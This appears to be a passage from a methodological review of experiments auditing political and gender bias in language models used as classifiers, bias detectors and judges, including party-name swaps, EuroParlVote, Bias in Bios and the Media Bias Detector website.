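A party name can be legitimate evidence of what a statement means. A "modern and objective" immigration policy probably means something different to the Greens than to the FPÖ, and a well-informed reader would take that into account. The experiment can't rule this out as an explanation of the main result. But the effect remained when Vallejo Vera and Driggers told the models to disregard party labels, so a researcher who wants classifications based on the words alone can't get them just by giving that instruction.

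This isn't evidence of a lean to the left, because "positive" here means favourable to immigration, not good, and the Greens and the FPÖ moved the labels by similar amounts in opposite directions. The models seem to have applied accurate stereotypes of both parties. A detector that does this would make its worst mistakes on texts that depart from their party's usual position, such as a Green call for stricter asylum rules.

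People do the same, as the ten coders in the original Austrian experiment showed. The study's preprint, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), estimates that naming the Greens made a "positive" label 22 percentage points more likely for people and 46 points more likely for models. The table's figure of 13.9 is lower than 46 because it averages over all 200 statements, including many so clear that no party name could change their label. The 46 is for a typical statement, whose chance of a "positive" label rose from about 14% to 60%.

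Only the models reacted to the SPÖ and the ÖVP. This may be a real difference from people, but the human experiment was less precise and could have missed a modest effect of these center parties. Each coder saw a statement with only one randomly chosen party (or none), while each model was given all five versions.

### Names swapped across 1.9 billion predictions

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, did the same with the names of people, countries and companies, on a much larger scale. They used four tasks for each type of name, such as judging sentiment, misconduct or financial risk. For each task, they had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentences with a gap for the name.

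Each sentence was meant to contain enough evidence to determine the label, regardless of which politician, company or country it named. In one, an actor announces an ambitious plan but "its funding claims collapsed when partners requested verification", so the correct label is "not credible" whether the actor is Sweden or Algeria. The team inserted the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries, and ran the sentences through 16 open models in three languages with four prompts, for a total of about 1.9 billion predictions.

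To score a name, they turned the model's label probabilities into a number that was higher for more favourable labels. They then compared it with the numbers for all the other names in the same sentence:

name score = (number for this name − average for all names) ÷ standard deviation over all names

The final score averages this over all the sentences. Zero means that the name has no more effect than an average one.

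Politicians from the left and center averaged 0.040, and those from the right and far right averaged −0.052. Donald Trump had the lowest score, −0.87, followed by Silvio Berlusconi and Marine Le Pen, while Jacinda Ardern had the highest, 0.55. The direction was the same in English, Russian and Chinese. Western countries averaged 0.277, and countries in the Global South averaged −0.053. Western companies also scored higher than those from the Global South, and defence and pharmaceutical firms scored below average.

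The results varied by task. Far-right politicians scored lowest when the model had to identify a politician's intent, because it associated them with labels such as "populism" and "lobbying". They scored slightly higher than everyone else when it had to judge leadership (0.017 against −0.003). Israel scored above average on three tasks and far below average on the one about breaches of international law.

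This design rules out two of the alternative explanations for Lin and colleagues' results, because the texts are identical and the scores don't depend on anyone's labels. Elbouanani and colleagues also checked whether artificial sentences are a good guide to real ones, using four existing datasets of news, tweets, financial text and fact-checked claims. For two versions of Llama-3-70B, scores from real and artificial sentences had correlations of 0.74 to 0.98. However, they had first rewritten the real sentences to remove clues to the person's identity.

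A politician's reputation is harder to separate from his politics. Viktor Yanukovych, the Ukrainian president who fled to Russia in 2014, has one of the five lowest scores, and the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny has the second highest. Neither score has much to do with left and right in the usual sense. The models may respond partly to scandal, courage or press coverage, which are unevenly distributed between the two sides. Elbouanani and colleagues warn that the scores may reflect something like knowledge of the world rather than unfairness. Using such knowledge could even be reasonable when a sentence leaves doubt about the label.

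The standardised scores also don't show how many articles would get a different label if a politician's name changed, which a newsroom would want to know. Suppose a sentence gets 0.58 with one politician's name, when the average is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.02. The politician's standardised score is −1. If the figures were 0.598, 0.600 and 0.002, the score would still be −1, although the name would have made almost no difference.

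This affects how to interpret the findings on model size and training. Ignoring the sign, larger models had higher average scores than smaller ones (0.105 against 0.076). But if the standard deviation comes from the same model, as the formula implies, a larger model could score higher because names shift its answers in a more consistent direction, even if the shifts are no larger.

Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, instead reduced the scores without reversing their direction. The size of the reduction is unclear because the paper gives the same pair of figures, 0.432 and 0.346, once for the overall strength of bias and once for differences between languages. If the figures describe overall strength, the effect is small by the paper's measure (a Cohen's d of 0.086).

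A simple remedy is to hide politicians' names. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which replacing them with fictitious names reduced the bias in sentiment labels, since the model had to rely more on the context. This should work well for detecting loaded language but less well for biased omissions, which a detector may only recognise if it knows who the article is about.

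### Naming the author or the outlet

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics. The same models then rated how much they agreed with each statement under ten conditions. In one condition the prompt named no author, and in the other nine it attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, or to a language model.

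When no author was named, average agreement was above 90%, whichever model had written the statement. Attributing statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four models. The drop was largest for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, at 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. In one case, DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China".

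Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) explains it more narrowly, as the models penalising a mismatch between an author and a position. DeepSeek's own explanation supports this account, since it included the objection that a Chinese person would be expected to uphold the One-China principle. A model's account of its reasons isn't proof, but the ratings on Gaza also support the narrower explanation. Attributing statements on Gaza to a Chinese person raised DeepSeek's agreement by about one point, which plain hostility to Chinese people wouldn't explain.

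International politics explains only part of the effect. If the eight topic groups were equal in size, it contributed about half of DeepSeek's overall drop in agreement, and agreement on the other seven groups still fell by three to four points on average. The experiment rules out differences in the text as the cause, but it can't show whether DeepSeek agrees less with Chinese authors in general or only when a statement doesn't fit the author's nationality. To test this, researchers would have to attribute statements on both sides of a dispute to the same author. If the poor fit is the cause, agreement should not fall when a Chinese author defends Beijing's position.

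The outlet's name is the most relevant name for media bias detection. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had models choose between left, center and right articles about the same event from AllSides, with or without the outlets' names. The names substantially affected the models' choices. Most models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets, though not left-leaning and centrist content. Telling models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, reached a similar conclusion about the articles language models cite.

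The articles were the same in both conditions, so the change must come from the outlets' names, but not necessarily from their politics. A model might favour an outlet because it is famous or has a reputation for accuracy, and those qualities may not be spread evenly across the political spectrum. Swapping the names on Fox News and New York Times articles would show how much the name matters for a given text, but not why. To test whether politics is the reason, researchers would also need to compare outlets with similar reputations for accuracy but different politics.

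### Changing the text a model learns from

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) changed the model itself, whereas the experiments so far measured the behaviour of finished models. The team gave copies of RoBERTa further training on news or Reddit posts from the left or the right, then fine-tuned each copy to detect hate speech and misinformation. The news articles were those Liu and colleagues had collected for *POLITICS*. Every copy had the same starting model, fine-tuning examples and settings, so any systematic difference between the copies must come from the extra text.

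The extra training shifted the models politically. On a questionnaire that scores social views from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative), training on left-wing Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's score from 2.97 to −3.03, although most of the other shifts were small. The training had less effect on overall performance. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each of the two classes, stayed between 88.3% and 88.8% on one of the two hate speech tests. On misinformation, it ranged from 86.0% for the model trained on right-wing Reddit posts to 88.6% for the one trained on left-wing news, compared with 88.8% for RoBERTa without the extra training.

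Feng and colleagues report that the left-leaning models were better at detecting hate speech against minorities, while the right-leaning ones tended to be better at detecting it against men and white people. The accuracy scores largely support this for hate speech against Black and white people. For hate speech against men, the model trained on right-wing news scored highest of the four, but the one trained on right-wing Reddit posts scored lowest, so political lean alone can't explain the results.

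The paper's precision and recall figures also change the meaning of the result.

| Further training on | Recall, Black people | Precision, Black people | Recall, white people | Precision, white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing news | 84.7% | 82.4% | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| Left-wing Reddit | 87.0% | 80.8% | 75.9% | 75.6% |
| Right-wing news | 85.3% | 79.2% | 72.6% | 80.9% |
| Right-wing Reddit | 87.4% | 76.4% | 73.0% | 82.1% |

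The right-leaning models caught about as much hate speech against Black people as the left-leaning ones, but they were less accurate because they raised more false alarms. The pattern is similar for Muslims, women and LGBTQ+ people. The table suggests that the right-leaning models' main fault is flagging harmless comments about minorities, which is unfair in a different way from overlooking attacks on them. One of the paper's printed examples could easily give another impression, because it is a racist remark about Asians that both right-leaning models missed.

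The misinformation results bear more directly on media bias. According to Feng and colleagues, the left-leaning models were stricter with false claims from right-leaning media and less sensitive to those from outlets such as CNN and the New York Times, while the right-leaning models did the reverse. Some outlets probably had too few items to support this finding. The model trained on left-wing news classified 96.30% of the National Review's items correctly, which matches 26 correct answers out of 27. With 27 items, one more mistake would have lowered that score by almost four points.

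The experiment shows that, apart from random variation, the training text caused the differences between the models, but it doesn't show that the text's politics caused them. Left-wing and right-wing forums also differ in vocabulary, in favourite subjects and in how often they mention each group. A model trained on posts that often mention Black people in angry arguments might become more likely to flag any such mention, whatever opinions the posts expressed. Feng and colleagues removed posts that a classifier considered hateful, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. They also prepared politically neutral collections, but the detection tests didn't include models trained on them, which would have been a useful comparison.

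Feng and colleagues then combined the partisan models and let them decide together.

| Test | Best single partisan model | Combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, by identity | 88.8% | 90.2% |
| Hate speech, by demographic group | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| Misinformation | 88.6% | 90.9% |

They attribute the gain of one to two points to the variety of political perspectives. That may be part of it, but combining models usually helps even when the models have no political differences, because their random mistakes partly cancel out. The right comparison would be a combination of four copies of RoBERTa trained on the same text in different random orders. Also, the gain is in overall accuracy, so the combined detector could still make more mistakes on one side's articles than on the other's.

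## Experiments on gender in classifiers

Audits for gender bias and political lean use much the same methods, mainly counterfactual pairs and comparisons of error rates. Gender words are easier to swap than party names, since most sentences about a woman could also be about a man. Labels are a bigger problem because people agree so little about gender bias in ordinary news, which makes tests that don't depend on such labels especially useful.

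### Comparing a sentence with its gender-swapped twin

MBIB uses RedditBias as detection data, but Barikeri and colleagues built it to test chatbots. They took phrases that annotators had marked as biased and replaced the word for the disadvantaged group with its counterpart, such as "wife" with "husband". They then calculated the perplexity of both versions, which is lower for text that a language model considers more likely:

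perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A model that has absorbed gender stereotypes should give "his niece is a nurse" a lower perplexity than "his nephew is a nurse". Barikeri and colleagues dropped pairs with extreme perplexities and ran a t-test on the rest. For paired texts, the statistic is:

t = average difference in perplexity ÷ (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √number of pairs)

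The difference is the stereotyped version's perplexity minus the swapped version's, so a negative t means that the model favours the stereotype.

DialoGPT is a small chatbot model trained on 147 million Reddit exchanges that its makers had filtered for offensive phrases. In tests, its t-value for gender was negative but not statistically significant, and it showed significant bias only against Jews and Muslims, each compared with Christians. The gender test had at most 253 pairs, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.18 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a weaker bias.

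Barikeri and colleagues also tried four ways of removing bias, such as further training on both versions of each sentence. For gender, all four tended to overshoot, and the model came to associate "nurse" more strongly with "father". One of them also cut the model's F1 on a dialogue task from 0.94 to 0.69.

Perplexity also depends on how common a word is. If "nephew" is rarer than "niece" in the training text, using it will raise a sentence's perplexity even when no stereotype is involved. Researchers could check this by making the same swap in sentences without stereotypes. A more basic limitation is that the test measures how probable sentences are under a model, not how the model labels them. A model could assign a high probability to a sexist remark appearing on Reddit and still correctly label it sexist.

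### Sentences edited until they are no longer sexist

"Call me sexist, but" tests the labels using more than 2,200 sentences that crowdworkers had edited to remove the sexism. Samory and colleagues trained classifiers on ordinary tweets, half of them sexist. When they replaced all the non-sexist tweets in the test set with edited sentences, the class-averaged F1 of a simple classifier that weighs individual words fell from about 90% to below 70%.

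The sexist half of the test stayed the same, so the whole drop came from false positives on the edited sentences. If the classifier was originally right about 90% of the texts in each class, it must have flagged roughly half of the edited sentences as sexist.

The original tweets made the task look too easy. A program that flagged every tweet containing a gendered word, such as "mother" or "waitress", scored 73% on them. When Samory and colleagues made edited sentences a quarter of the training data, classifiers did as well or better on the edited test and no worse on the original one. But the best of these classifiers scored only 63% on the questionnaire statements.

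The edited sentences often still mention women, so researchers can use them to check whether a classifier treats any such mention as a sign of sexism. Because the dataset has no matching sentences about men, they can't use it to check whether the classifier treats women and men differently.

### False alarms on words for women

Park, Shin and Fung (2018) made that comparison in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*. They filled templates such as "You are a (adjective) (identity term)" to create 576 pairs of sentences that differed only in gender. They tested pre-BERT neural networks, training some on 18,000 tweets labelled for sexism and others on 60,000 labelled for abuse. The table gives the range across nine versions of the detector for each dataset.

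| Training data | AUC on ordinary tweets | AUC on template sentences | Gap in false-positive rates | Gap in miss rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist tweets | 0.85–0.91 | 0.54–0.66 | 14–37 points | 13–32 points |
| Abusive tweets | 0.92–0.96 | 0.85–1.00 | 0–5 points | 0–4 points |

The sexism detectors did well on ordinary tweets but only slightly better than guessing on the template sentences. They tended to flag sentences containing words for women, and a detector trained on one existing dataset labelled "You are a good woman" sexist. Park and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which words for women were common in sexist tweets and rare in harmless ones. The ordinary test tweets had the same imbalance, so testing on them couldn't reveal the problem.

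Part of the poor result comes from the test, because its templates count insults such as "You are a disgusting man" as texts to flag, although a sexism detector has little reason to flag them. The false alarms on compliments are harder to attribute to the test.

Adding a gender-swapped copy of the training tweets cut one network's gap in false-positive rates from 25 points to 4 and barely changed its AUC on ordinary tweets (0.887 before, 0.879 after). Also using word representations with less gender stereotyping reduced the gap to 3 points. The detector then treated women and men almost equally, but it was still poor at telling insults from compliments in the template sentences, with an AUC of 0.67.

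### What newer models do

Newer language models don't consistently raise many false alarms. GPT-3.5 flagged many harmless texts in MBIB's gender task, but *Beyond Binary Moderation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mostly made the opposite error on comments from the programming site GitHub. The model raised only six false alarms but missed sexism or misogyny in 103 of 440 cases, including a comment with the phrase "Mean Girls".

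The definition of sexism in the prompt also affects which comments a model wrongly flags as sexist. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra on Arabic comments that annotators had labelled for sexism against women. With a gender-neutral definition and no examples, the model caught 87.5% of the sexist comments, but only 65% of the comments it flagged were sexist according to the annotators. Using the annotators' definition reduced false alarms by about 13%, and the model still caught nearly the same share of sexist comments. Criticism of men accounted for 22 of the 115 false alarms that occurred only with the gender-neutral definition, but only one of the 89 that occurred only with the annotators' definition. Some of those 22 may have been reasonable answers, because a gender-neutral definition also covers sexism against men.

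A speaker's gender can also affect whether a model classifies the speaker's claim as true. In *Unequal Verdicts*, Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) took 8,243 political claims from Liar, the fact-checking dataset in MBIB's cognitive bias task. They gave each speaker a neutral, a male and a female job title, such as "Assembly Member", "Assemblyman" and "Assemblywoman", and asked six models whether the claim was true.

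Depending on the model, switching between the male and female titles changed the verdict on 6.5% to 23.6% of the claims. But most of these changes cancelled out, and the largest gap in error rates was only 2.8 percentage points. Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-3 12B showed the clearest pattern, calling claims false more often when the speaker was a man. Phi-4 and Qwen-3 called claims false very slightly more often when the speaker was a woman, and GPT-4.1 Mini showed no significant tendency.

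Some of the changed verdicts probably had nothing to do with gender. The models ran at their default settings, which usually involve some randomness, so they could give different answers to the same prompt. Llama-3.2 3B changed 23.1% to 23.6% of its verdicts whichever two titles were compared, which looks more like noise than a reaction to gender. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to measure how often a verdict changes when the title stays the same. The differences in direction are better evidence of gender bias, because random changes should favour neither sex.

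GPT-4.1 Mini's verdict for the neutral title differed from the other two, which matched, on 7.4% of claims, compared with 3.0% for the male title and 3.5% for the female one. Chalehchaleh and colleagues suggest that explicit gender words may activate the model's safety training. A simpler explanation is that "Male Judge" and "Female Judge" are both unusual phrases, unlike "Judge".

### EuroParlVote: guessing a speaker's gender

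*Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, September 2025) introduced EuroParlVote. The dataset links about 22,000 European Parliament speeches in 24 languages to the speakers' votes and records each speaker's gender, age, country and political group. The test set has 1,548 speeches, half from members who voted for a proposal and half from members who voted against it.

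In the first task, five models predicted from the text of a speech whether the speaker was a man or a woman. Men gave 59% of the test speeches, so a program that always predicted "male" would be right 59% of the time. The error rates below are calculated from the paper's accuracy and F1 scores, except for Llama's, which Yang and colleagues report.

| Model | Accuracy | Women taken for men | Men taken for women |
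|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0% | 71% | 18% |
| Mistral Large | 63.6% | 64% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.2% | 50–55% | 21–24% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64.3% | 32% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 29% | 46% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that language models often take women for men, which is true of three of the models, but Claude and GPT-4o more often took men for women. GPT-4o recognised 71% of the women and only 54% of the men, yet its F1 is lower for women (0.60) than for men (0.62). Because the test had fewer women than men, each man it took for a woman counted more heavily against its F1 for women.

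The models' explanations relied on stereotypes. Yang and colleagues examined 200 of GPT-4o's most confident mistakes and found that it often associated formal, analytical language with men and social or environmental concerns with women. It classified one man as a woman partly because he spoke about women's rights in Iran. Gemini classified a French-speaking woman as a man because of the masculine plurals "heureux" and "tous", but neither word appears in the speech as printed. Even if she had used them, they would be weak evidence of her gender, since French uses masculine plurals for mixed groups.

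Fine-tuning on 5,000 speeches worsened the imbalance. Llama's F1 for women fell from 0.37 to 0.20 and Mistral's from 0.45 to 0.32, while both models' accuracy changed by less than two points.

These results are weak evidence of whether a model judges texts fairly. A bias detector that can't tell a speaker's gender might still have equal false-positive rates, wrongly flagging 10% of fair speeches by women and 10% of those by men. Another might identify every speaker's gender correctly and wrongly flag fair speeches by women twice as often as those by men. A detector could also treat women worse without identifying their gender, for example by penalising a style that more women use. The stereotypes in the explanations are a reason to test whether a model's judgments are fair, but they can't replace that test.

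### EuroParlVote: predicting votes

The second task comes closer to such a test. The models read the topic and the speech, then predicted whether the speaker had voted for or against the proposal. Yang and colleagues repeated the task with different statements about the speaker's gender. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent.

| Model | No gender given | All "male" | All "female" | Correct gender | Swapped gender |
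|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.1 | 67.6 | 63.3 | 66.5 | 65.7 |
| Mistral Large | 75.4 | 77.8 | 70.6 | 77.0 | 73.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80.6 | 81.4 | 78.3 | 82.0 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.1 | 82.3 | 81.4 | 82.8 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 83.9 | 83.8 |

Every model was least accurate when the prompt described all the speakers as women, although the difference was negligible for GPT-4o. Accuracy fell mostly on "against" votes, so the models seem to have predicted support more often when speakers were labelled as women. These figures measure the effect of the label and don't show whether the models predicted real women's votes less accurately than men's.

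Some of the differences are also noise. The "correct" and "swapped" runs together give each speech a male label once and a female label once, as do the "all male" and "all female" runs, so both pairs should have the same average accuracy. Claude's averages are 82.1% and 79.9%, a large enough discrepancy to make its three-point gap between male and female labels hard to trust. Mistral's seven-point gap and Llama's four-point gap are more convincing, because each model's two averages differ by a point or less.

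Accuracy also varied between political groups. These are the results in percent when the prompt mentioned neither gender nor group:

| Political group | Llama | Mistral | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left (far left) | 47 | 70 | 66 | 68 | 75 |
| Greens (left) | 61 | 65 | 62 | 65 | 66 |
| Socialists and Democrats (center-left) | 89 | 80 | 74 | 76 | 88 |
| Renew (center) | 86 | 83 | 86 | 81 | 88 |
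| European People's Party (center-right) | 81 | 79 | 78 | 80 | 83 |
| Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 54 | 79 | 76 | 76 | 84 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 60 | 79 | 72 | 80 | 86 |

Yang and colleagues call this a left-centrist bias. "Centrist" fits the figures better than "left" because four of the five models did worst on the Greens and all five did better on both right-wing groups than on the Left. Yang and colleagues suggest that far-right speeches may be more uniform or direct, which would make the votes easier to predict.

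The groups' voting habits may explain part of the pattern. About 88% of the votes in the training data were "for", but Yang and colleagues balanced the test set, which gave more weight to groups that often vote against proposals. Identity and Democracy, for example, supplies 6% of the training speeches and 16% of the test speeches. A model that predicts "for" too often, as Llama did, will do well on groups that usually support proposals and badly on those that often oppose them, regardless of what it has learned about their politics.

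Telling the models which group the speaker belonged to usually improved their predictions. For example, Gemini's accuracy on the Conservatives and Reformists rose from 76% to 87%. Simply predicting that each member voted with their group's majority would be right 88% of the time, more often than any of the models without group names. Votes depend heavily on party discipline, so a wrong prediction doesn't necessarily mean the model misread the speech.

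GPT-4o often mistook criticism for opposition. For example, one speaker called a policy's implementation disappointing and slow but wanted to move forward, and the model wrongly predicted a vote against. A media bias detector that confuses tone with position could misjudge the political lean of a critical news article.

### Guessing occupations from biographies

Bias in Bios, a dataset of online biographies, allows a clearer comparison of errors. Each biography comes with the person's gender and occupation, so the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about bias. Biswas and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B guess each person's occupation and compared its answers for women and men in the same sector.

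| Occupation guessed | Sector | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Healthcare | 2.8% | 30.0% |
| Physician | Healthcare | 57.1% | 42.3% |
| Teacher | Education | 3.5% | 9.8% |

These are flagging rates, not error rates, so the gaps may partly reflect the jobs that the women and men in the data really had. To find unfair errors, an auditor would have to compare women and men in the same job, such as female and male nurses or female and male physicians. In the audit's other dataset, which contains online comments, Biswas and colleagues compared only religious and racial groups, not women and men.

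*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports accuracy by gender for a Llama-3.1 model on a smaller version of the dataset. The model correctly identified the occupations of 76.4% of women and 69.2% of men. The accuracy gaps between women and men within occupations were much larger, with a root mean square of 28.5 points. If the model did 30 points better on female nurses than on male nurses, and 30 points better on male surgeons than on female surgeons, the average gap would be zero but the root mean square would be 30. In a small dataset, however, occupations with few women or men can show large gaps by chance.

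Prompting the model to be less biased raised its accuracy for both sexes but widened the difference between them, from 7.2 to 8.6 points.

Results also vary greatly between models. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tested 16 small open models on 30,000 biographies. On average, the models were 17.8 points less accurate than the most accurate one, and their gender gap was 10.4 points larger than the smallest gap. This gap, too, compares how often a model assigns each occupation to women and to men, not how often it is wrong.

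### What researchers have hardly tested

None of these experiments tests whether a detector can detect that women are under-represented in the news. Chalehchaleh and colleagues cite a study by Dacon and Liu that found this pattern in news abstracts, but finding it requires counting across many texts. Researchers could give a detector sets of articles that differ only in how many women they quote, and check whether it flags the imbalance.

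Women are also under-represented in the test data. Before the researchers added their own versions, 507 statements in the Liar data had a male job title for the speaker and only 114 had a female one. According to Chalehchaleh and colleagues, Sobhani and Delany found that fake news datasets contain more texts associated with men, and that classifiers trained on them do better on such texts.

Non-binary people are almost entirely absent from these tests. Yang and colleagues recorded members of the European Parliament as male or female, mostly from the pronouns in their Wikipedia articles, and the gender labels in Bias in Bios are also binary. Barikeri and colleagues acknowledge that their gender test covers only women and men, and they group other gender identities with sexual orientation in a separate category. *Unequal Verdicts* includes neutral job titles such as "Judge", but these leave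 the speaker's gender open. A direct test would have to state that the judge is non-binary.

Most of the evidence is in English, and results from one language may not apply to another. In the Arabic experiment, the annotators' definition reduced false alarms by about a quarter on Moroccan comments but not at all on Saudi ones. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tested in German endorsed sexist views about men more often than sexist views about women. *Dataset Creation and Baseline Models for Sexism Detection in Hausa* (2025) reports that detectors for Hausa, a major West African language, have trouble with subtle sexism, but a detector's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it treats women and men equally.

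EuroParlVote covers 24 languages, but its main results combine them. Translating the speeches lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting votes from 84% to between 76% and 78%, so researchers can't just test English translations instead. Gender swaps are also harder to make in many languages than in English. In German, changing a judge from a man to a woman means changing the article and the noun ("der Richter", "die Richterin") and often the pronouns, and the masculine form can also refer to a judge of either sex.

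## Audits of the text that models write and of systems in use

The audits described so far gave a model a text and checked its answer. Auditors can also ask a model to write something and then judge the writing. This is closer to how most people use a chatbot, and it doesn't require labelled news articles. The judge is usually another language model, because few researchers can afford to have people read 100,000 essays.

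### How a judge's mistakes affect the result

A judge that recognises one side's slant better than the other's will find a lean in a model that has none. Suppose a model writes 100 left-slanted and 100 right-slanted articles. If the judge recognises 90 of the left-slanted articles and 60 of the right-slanted ones, and calls the rest neutral, the audit will report a clear lean to the left. If people had labelled a sample of the articles, the auditors would know both recognition rates and could correct the counts (90 ÷ 0.9 and 60 ÷ 0.6 are both 100). Without that sample, they can't tell whether the lean comes from the model or the judge.

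How often a judge makes mistakes depends on what it has to decide. Readers often disagree about whether a news article is biased, but they can usually tell whether an essay supports a given proposal. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) had two annotators sort 500 model-written texts on political issues into five stances, from "only pro" to "only con", or mark them as refusals. The annotators disagreed on only 14 texts (alpha = 0.97), presumably in part because they belonged to the team that wrote the guidelines.

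Röttger and colleagues then tested 13 language models as judges and chose Llama-3.1 70B, which had a class-averaged F1 of 0.77 on these texts and 0.78 on 900 later ones. Most of its errors confused "only" with "mostly", and it almost never mistook support for opposition. These results are good by the standards of this field. But to infer a political lean from support for a proposal, researchers must also compare that support with the views of parties or voters, and their choice of comparison can change the conclusion.

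### Summaries written from the left and the right

In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested nine models as both detectors and writers. Each model first labelled 12,000 articles from Baly and colleagues' AllSides collection as left, center or right. It then wrote four summaries of about 100 tokens for each of another 1,000 articles: faithful, centrist, left-wing and right-wing. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the nine, labelled all the summaries. The table shows the five commercial models, with Gemini's accuracy calculated from its kappa.

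| Model | Accuracy in labelling articles | Left-wing summaries judged "left" | Right-wing summaries judged "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 85% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 89% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47% | 64% | 53% |
| Grok 4 | 43% | 95% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 52% | 32% |

Gemini, the judge, matched only 47% of the labels when it read full articles, while guessing would match 33%. The labels partly explain the low score, since most of them probably come from the outlet's rating. The score still makes the results for faithful summaries hard to interpret. Gemini gave 41% to 44% of the commercial models' faithful summaries the same label as the original article, but even perfect summaries would probably not have scored much higher.

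The left-wing and right-wing summaries are a better test, because the researchers know which slant they asked for. All five models succeeded more often with left-wing summaries. The models may give right-wing summaries a weaker slant, or Gemini may be worse at recognising it. Gemini recognised the slant in 83% of Grok's right-wing summaries, so it can do so when the slant is strong enough. This favours the first explanation, but human labels for a few hundred summaries would be better evidence. Comparisons between the models that wrote the summaries are safer, because Gemini judged them all.

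When Gemini's label didn't match the requested slant, it was usually "center" and rarely the opposite slant. Kennedy and colleagues found the same tendency when the models labelled articles. They suggest that cautious safety training pushes models towards the center, and that Grok is more partisan on request because it has looser restrictions. They didn't compare any model before and after safety training, so this remains a guess.

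### Models that judge their own articles

Another approach is to have models judge their own articles. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) had seven small open models each write a Democratic and a Republican article on each of 1,000 political topics. Each model then read its own two articles on a topic in random order, without being told how they had been written, and chose the one it preferred.

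All seven models chose the Democratic article more often than the Republican one. Microsoft's Phi-4 did so 76% of the time, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral's model each 59%, and Cohere's 52%, which chance could easily explain. When Qwen could also choose a neutral article, it picked the Democratic one 45% of the time, the neutral one 34% and the Republican one 21%. In a similar test with economic headlines, Qwen chose the socialist article over the capitalist one 67% of the time, but Mistral's model was almost evenly split.

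This method avoids an outside judge, but a model might prefer its Democratic articles because it writes them better, perhaps having learned from more good journalism of that kind. The preference would then reflect skill rather than opinion. Researchers could test for this by giving the models pairs of articles that human readers had rated as equally well written. The intended slant also wasn't always obvious, as people who read a sample of the articles identified it only 75% of the time.

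Kennedy and colleagues also summarise a result from *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News*, in which Trhlik and Stenetorp analysed 56,700 generated articles. Models trained to follow instructions aligned more strongly with ideological narratives than the same models without that training. This appears to conflict with the idea that safety training pushes models towards the centre, though training a model to follow instructions is different from training it to be cautious.

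### The Media Bias Detector and how people check it

*The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website of the same name that uses language models to judge human journalism. Five times a day, a program records the homepages of 21 news publishers and collects their most prominent articles. GPT-4o reads the top 20 from each publisher without being told which publisher it is. It writes a short analysis of each article's political lean and then scores the lean from −5 to +5. It scores tone in the same way, and language models also label the topic and mark each sentence as fact, opinion or quotation. In 2024, when the project covered ten publishers, it collected over 150,000 articles.

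Users can compare publishers by topic and date, but the site doesn't rank them by bias. PennMAP, the University of Pennsylvania project behind it, argues that judgments about bias are inevitably biased too.

People check the topic labels more thoroughly than the political lean labels. Annotators review the topics of about 150 articles a day, and in June 2025 they found 86.5% of the topic labels correct. For political lean, the team ran a single test in which three PhD students in communication read 50 articles, each followed by GPT-4o's analysis, and said whether they agreed with the analysis. They agreed 73% of the time and somewhat agreed another 13%.

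This test would miss some errors. A student who would have scored an article 0 on her own might accept a well-argued 2, and the test would count that as agreement. If all of GPT-4o's scores were slightly too far to one side, the students might not object. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the model's answer can influence the rater, but argue that users care about whether a label seems reasonable. That standard is fair for a website, but researchers who use the scores as data need stronger evidence, such as scores from a second group of raters who judge the articles before seeing GPT-4o's answer.

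In CSSLab's *Mapping Media Bias*, a data scientist on the project says that an early comparison found a very high correlation between GPT-4's labels and human labels. But the correlation can be high even if GPT-4's scores are all too far to the left by the same amount.

A constant error cancels out when users compare two publishers, but it may not cancel in other comparisons. Haider and colleagues report that headlines often lean more Republican than the articles beneath them. GPT-4o scored the headlines with a separate prompt that also stated the article's topic. It tends to associate immigration and crime with Republicans whatever an article argues, and a ten-word headline gives it little else to go on, so part of the difference may come from how GPT-4o scores headlines.

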